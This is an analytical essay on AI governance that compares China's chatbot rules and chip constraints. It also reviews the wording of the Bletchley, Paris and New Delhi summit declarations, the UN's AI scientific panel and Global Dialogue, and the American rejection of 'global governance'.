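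The generative AI measures became milder during the looser period. The draft of April 2023 required a chatbot's output to be true and accurate, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version dropped the fines and asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Since then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules and has kept its influence through yearly updates of the framework.

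This pattern supports the deregulatory argument in one respect, because Chinese officials evidently believe that strict rules slow growth. But it also makes the statistics misleading. If a government relaxes its rules when companies struggle and tightens them when companies do well, the strictest rules will coincide with the best years, and anyone comparing those years would wrongly conclude that regulation helps.

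Chips are the other difficulty. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The generative AI measures took effect ten months later, so Chinese developers have faced both constraints for nearly the whole period. ChinaTalk describes them as short of computing power compared with American companies, and the New York Times article describes regulation as "another layer of constraint" on top of the chip shortage. A company with too few chips can't train a larger model even if it has little paperwork. But Baidu's reported six-month delay is some evidence that the paperwork also slowed developers, at least early on.

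American companies also attribute much of Chinese developers' success to "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. If they were right, China's progress would show only that a follower can regulate and still catch up with a less regulated leader. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by yjernite, replies that the companies' own figures show these developers had minimal access to the American models.

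Chinese companies also have a protected home market, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. A domestic rule raises costs for every chatbot provider competing there, without driving customers to foreign rivals that don't comply. European developers have no such protection. Comparing public chatbots in China with AI tools that companies build for their own staff would be more informative, since the generative AI measures cover only the chatbots and both depend on the same chips.

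Even a good estimate of what it costs to comply with China's rules would be a poor guide to the cost of complying with the bills in Washington and Sacramento. Much of the compliance work in China goes into controlling political speech on every subject a user might raise, with new test questions every month, and no American frontier bill requires anything like it. There is also almost no evidence from China on what it costs to publish a safety framework or report a loss of control, because China has not yet imposed such duties.

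## The dispute over "global governance" at the AI summits and the United Nations

China's leaders promote the "global governance" of AI and Trump's officials reject it, yet both countries signed the declarations of the first international AI summit, in Britain in 2023, and the fourth, in India in 2026. Neither text obliged governments to do much, so both countries could sign. At the third summit, in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that was no more binding than the other two.

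### Bletchley

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 disagreed about regulation. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, China's rules for chatbots had taken effect less than three months earlier, and Britain had recently decided against a new law. Twenty-eight countries and the EU still agreed on a text. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has one main sentence on how to make rules, which says only that countries "should consider the importance of" a "pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory ...".

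Each camp could find its own policy in that phrase. "Pro-innovation" came from the title of Britain's white paper, and proportionality is a basic principle of EU law. "Governance and regulatory" suited countries with or without a statute. Since a government only has to consider the importance of such an approach, it is hard to think of a policy that would break the promise. The declaration was consistent with the EU adopting heavy fines, China requiring companies to file their chatbots with the state, and Trump revoking Biden's reporting order.

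In firmer language, the governments resolved to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the time of the summit, and a year later nine countries and the EU launched a network of such bodies. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not a member. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has since had a second edition.

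The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is best known for the companies' pledge to publish safety frameworks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also made a fairly specific promise to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe, though China did not sign it. The Paris summit was to be the next milestone for this work, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

### Paris

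France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe how a working group of 29 states, along with companies, international organisations and campaigners, spent seven months mapping the subject before the summit. The group used "governance" in its umbrella sense, to include everything from technical standards to public policies.

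The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), uses "governance" five times and never uses "regulation". Its signatories "recognize the need for inclusive multistakeholder dialogues and cooperation on AI governance". The closest they come to a duty is a renewed commitment to start a dialogue and a scientific panel at the United Nations. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records the EU's approval of the text as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed at first, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64 signatories.

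Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain were not among them. Washington gave no detailed reason, so the best evidence of its reasons is Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at the summit. Vance had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). He also attacked the EU's laws on privacy and online content for the costs they impose on American companies.

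The speech's criticism of those laws was not a good argument against signing the statement, which contained none of them. Signing would not have obliged the United States to regulate anyone. The administration may have had other objections, since the text also endorses gender equality, environmental goals and several UN processes.

Britain made almost the opposite complaint. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address harder questions of national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, but its objection on security was fair. At Bletchley the governments had named cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control as particular worries, whereas the Paris text has one short paragraph on trust and safety. The objection on governance was less convincing, because the governments at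 Bletchley, with Britain as host, had used similarly vague language, asking countries to "consider the importance of" an approach.

### New Delhi

The American position had hardened by the time of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and led the US delegation, declared that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He spoke on a Friday, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The summit's declaration appeared late on Saturday, and Fortune (2026) reported that the United States had endorsed it.

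The wording of the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) shows how that was possible. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "governance", "regulation" or "safety". Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Britain, along with the EU and a UN fund for farming. The signatories only "take note" of most of the summit's initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI. In UN usage, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

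India evidently did not object to the word "governance", which it had put in the title of its own guidelines three months earlier. Leaving it out may have been necessary to get the United States to sign. Brookings reads the American signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

Kratsios objected to international governance of AI, not to all governance. He wanted governance to be "local", and he accepted that rules which protect the public help people trust AI. For American companies, he favoured regulation by sector and by use. He described international governance as "bureaucracies and centralized control", but none of the summit texts would have created these.

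| Text | Main powers | Operative words on governance | What a state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (2023) | the US, Britain, China and the EU signed | "should consider the importance of" | support safety research and keep talking |
| Paris (2025) | China and the EU signed; the US and Britain refused | "recognize the need for" dialogues | help to start the UN panel and dialogue |
| New Delhi (2026) | the US, Britain, China, Russia and the EU signed | none | nothing specific |
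| UN resolution (2025) | adopted without a vote | "a platform to discuss" | nothing; the duties fall on UN bodies |

### What the United Nations created

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the August resolution that set up both, gives them very little power. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Both cover only non-military AI, and their staff must be drawn from the UN's existing resources.

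Neither body can write a binding rule, inspect a developer or punish anyone. The General Assembly couldn't give them such powers over companies, because its resolutions are only recommendations except on the UN's internal business. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States has a veto there.

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, though it could easily have asked for one. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025).

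Its tone changed within a month. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes Kratsios telling the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". In February 2026 the United States insisted on a vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American delegate urged the UN to return to its core missions "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies. Newsday quotes her as adding that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

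This description of the panel is wrong. The administration refused to be regulated by the panel, but the panel had declined even to offer advice on regulation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the panel presented its first findings in July, its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

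A better argument for the American position is that the process might lead to binding rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also calls its reports policy-relevant but not prescriptive. It published its first assessment in 1990, governments agreed a climate treaty in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on rich countries' emissions in 1997. The AI dialogue also has a possible next step, since its co-chairs must hold talks between governments in 2027 to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international governance. An official who dislikes the likely result has some reason to object early.

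But the climate case also limits that worry, because the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and so was never bound by it. A scientific panel can make a treaty more likely, but it can't make a country join. Other governments could still affect American companies by writing the panel's findings into their own laws, though they can already do that with any scientific report.

The administration does not oppose all international influence over AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Trump's 2025 order on AI exports seeks worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and "governance models". In June 2026 the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing that May, both governments confirmed that they would hold talks on AI. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for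 AI Governance?* (2026), one contributor quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on plans for a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. All of this is international governance in the broad sense, but the administration objects to the kind in which 193 countries have an equal say.

### The first dialogue

The dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6, 2026. The UN invited all its members, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

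Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who chaired it with Egriselda López of El Salvador, had hoped that it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", as ITU (2026), the UN's telecoms agency, quotes him. He was alluding to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The result was much more modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified:

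- AI has great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries remain divided by their access to computing power, data and skills.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially children's, at every stage.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would dispute these points in public. They also come from a summary that the two chairs wrote, so no state has formally agreed to them.

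During the preparations, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. A diplomat from a poor country who asks for AI governance may therefore mainly want chips and training, while a safety researcher who uses the same words wants limits on developers. The diplomat's priority is easy to understand because, according to the panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else.

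### China's proposals and an African view

China has made this demand for capacity central to its diplomacy. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points, mostly on subjects such as infrastructure, data, open-source software and energy. One point concerns safety, including assessing risks and treating them according to their level. The plan also supports the UN panel and dialogue. Its title uses *zhili*, a word that suggests an authority putting things in order, but the plan's proposals are non-binding and give no authority power over developers.

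At the same event, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set it up in July 2026, and China's legislature ratified it in November. The agreement is more formal than anything the summits produced, because states that ratify it accept legal obligations to one another. But Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from supervising developers. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy experts, some of whom saw the organisation as being for show. No Western country and few African countries had joined. The experts also thought China had helped other countries build capacity more by releasing models for free than through diplomacy.

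The Global Center on AI Governance's *What is AI Governance?*, by the South African researcher Rachel Adams, gives a fuller account of what African countries need. Adams uses "governance" as the umbrella term and "regulation" only for binding law. She argues that governance in Africa has to do six things: share AI's benefits fairly, protect human rights and the environment, build African AI for African problems, prevent the exploitation of people and land anywhere in the supply chain, make clear who is accountable, and build trust.

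Adams wants some of this to be law. She doubts that companies can govern themselves when there is no agreed way to monitor the risks, and thinks self-governance has already let harms go unpunished. She also worries that compliance costs could overwhelm small African firms that compete with foreign ones. Of the items on her list, the New Delhi text covers benefits, local innovation and trust reasonably well. It does not mention human rights, exploitation or accountability, which are the items that would most often require someone to stop doing something.

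### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for deliberately vague wording that lets governments which disagree sign the same text and read it differently. The classic example is Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The English version calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in the war, without specifying whether that means all of them. The resolution became a basis for the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, and people still argue about the absence of "the" before "territories".

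Supporters of vague texts on AI similarly argue that governments that would never accept a common rule can at least meet, compare evidence and get used to working together. A moderator quoted by the Global Network Initiative argued that norms and meetings can give direction "while regulation follows". In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call the dialogue a rare opportunity as places for such cooperation become fewer.

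The record partly supports this. Without a vague sentence on regulation, China, the EU and the United States would probably not have signed together at Bletchley, and the later summits might not have happened. But the lasting results came from the precise parts of the texts. The research network followed from a promise to support research, and the UN panel from a decision to create one. No later commitment can be traced to the sentence about a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, or to the one in which the Paris signatories recognized a need for dialogue.

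The Paris statement ignored the Seoul ministers' promise to work on risk thresholds, even though the promise was specific and had a target date. The ministers faced no consequences for breaking it, just as companies faced few for publishing their safety frameworks late.

Critics think vague texts do harm because a government can endorse a word, take credit for it and accept no duty. The texts do allow this, since a minister who endorsed all three summit declarations could truthfully claim to support safe and trustworthy AI without having changed any law. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that governance needs "financing & measurable progress". The New Delhi declaration fails that standard because it contains no sum of money and no target.

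It is harder to show that the vague texts displaced stricter ones. In the same period, governments negotiated a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. So the summits did not stop willing countries from accepting duties. But to win those signatures, the treaty's drafters had to let each country decide how far to apply the duties directly to private companies. When governments disagree this much, binding texts tend to be ambiguous too.

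The damage is clearer where a government rejects advice as if it were control. Because "global governance" can mean a yearly report or a world regulator, an official can justify voting against the report by attacking the idea of a regulator. American voters who heard only the speeches might think their country had blocked an international AI agency, though the UN had not created one. The practical harm so far is modest, because the panel was appointed and published its findings anyway. It could grow, since the experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard agreed that American participation would improve any forum's chances of progress, and most of the leading developers are American.

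A more exact vocabulary would make the disagreement easier to judge. A government could accept shared evidence but refuse shared rules, or accept a duty to report incidents but refuse licensing, and others could see which commitments it had accepted. Britain's planned Manchester Compact, with its guardrails on incident reports and independent checks, is closer to this level of precision than the earlier summit texts. Exact vocabulary would not end the disagreement, however, because the administration also dislikes the panel's subject. Kratsios has called the focus on existential risk an "ideological fixation".

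The UN dialogue meets again in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, the last session the General Assembly has mandated. If the "common understandings" due that year include something specific, such as a deadline for telling other countries about an escaped model, governments will have to accept or refuse it.
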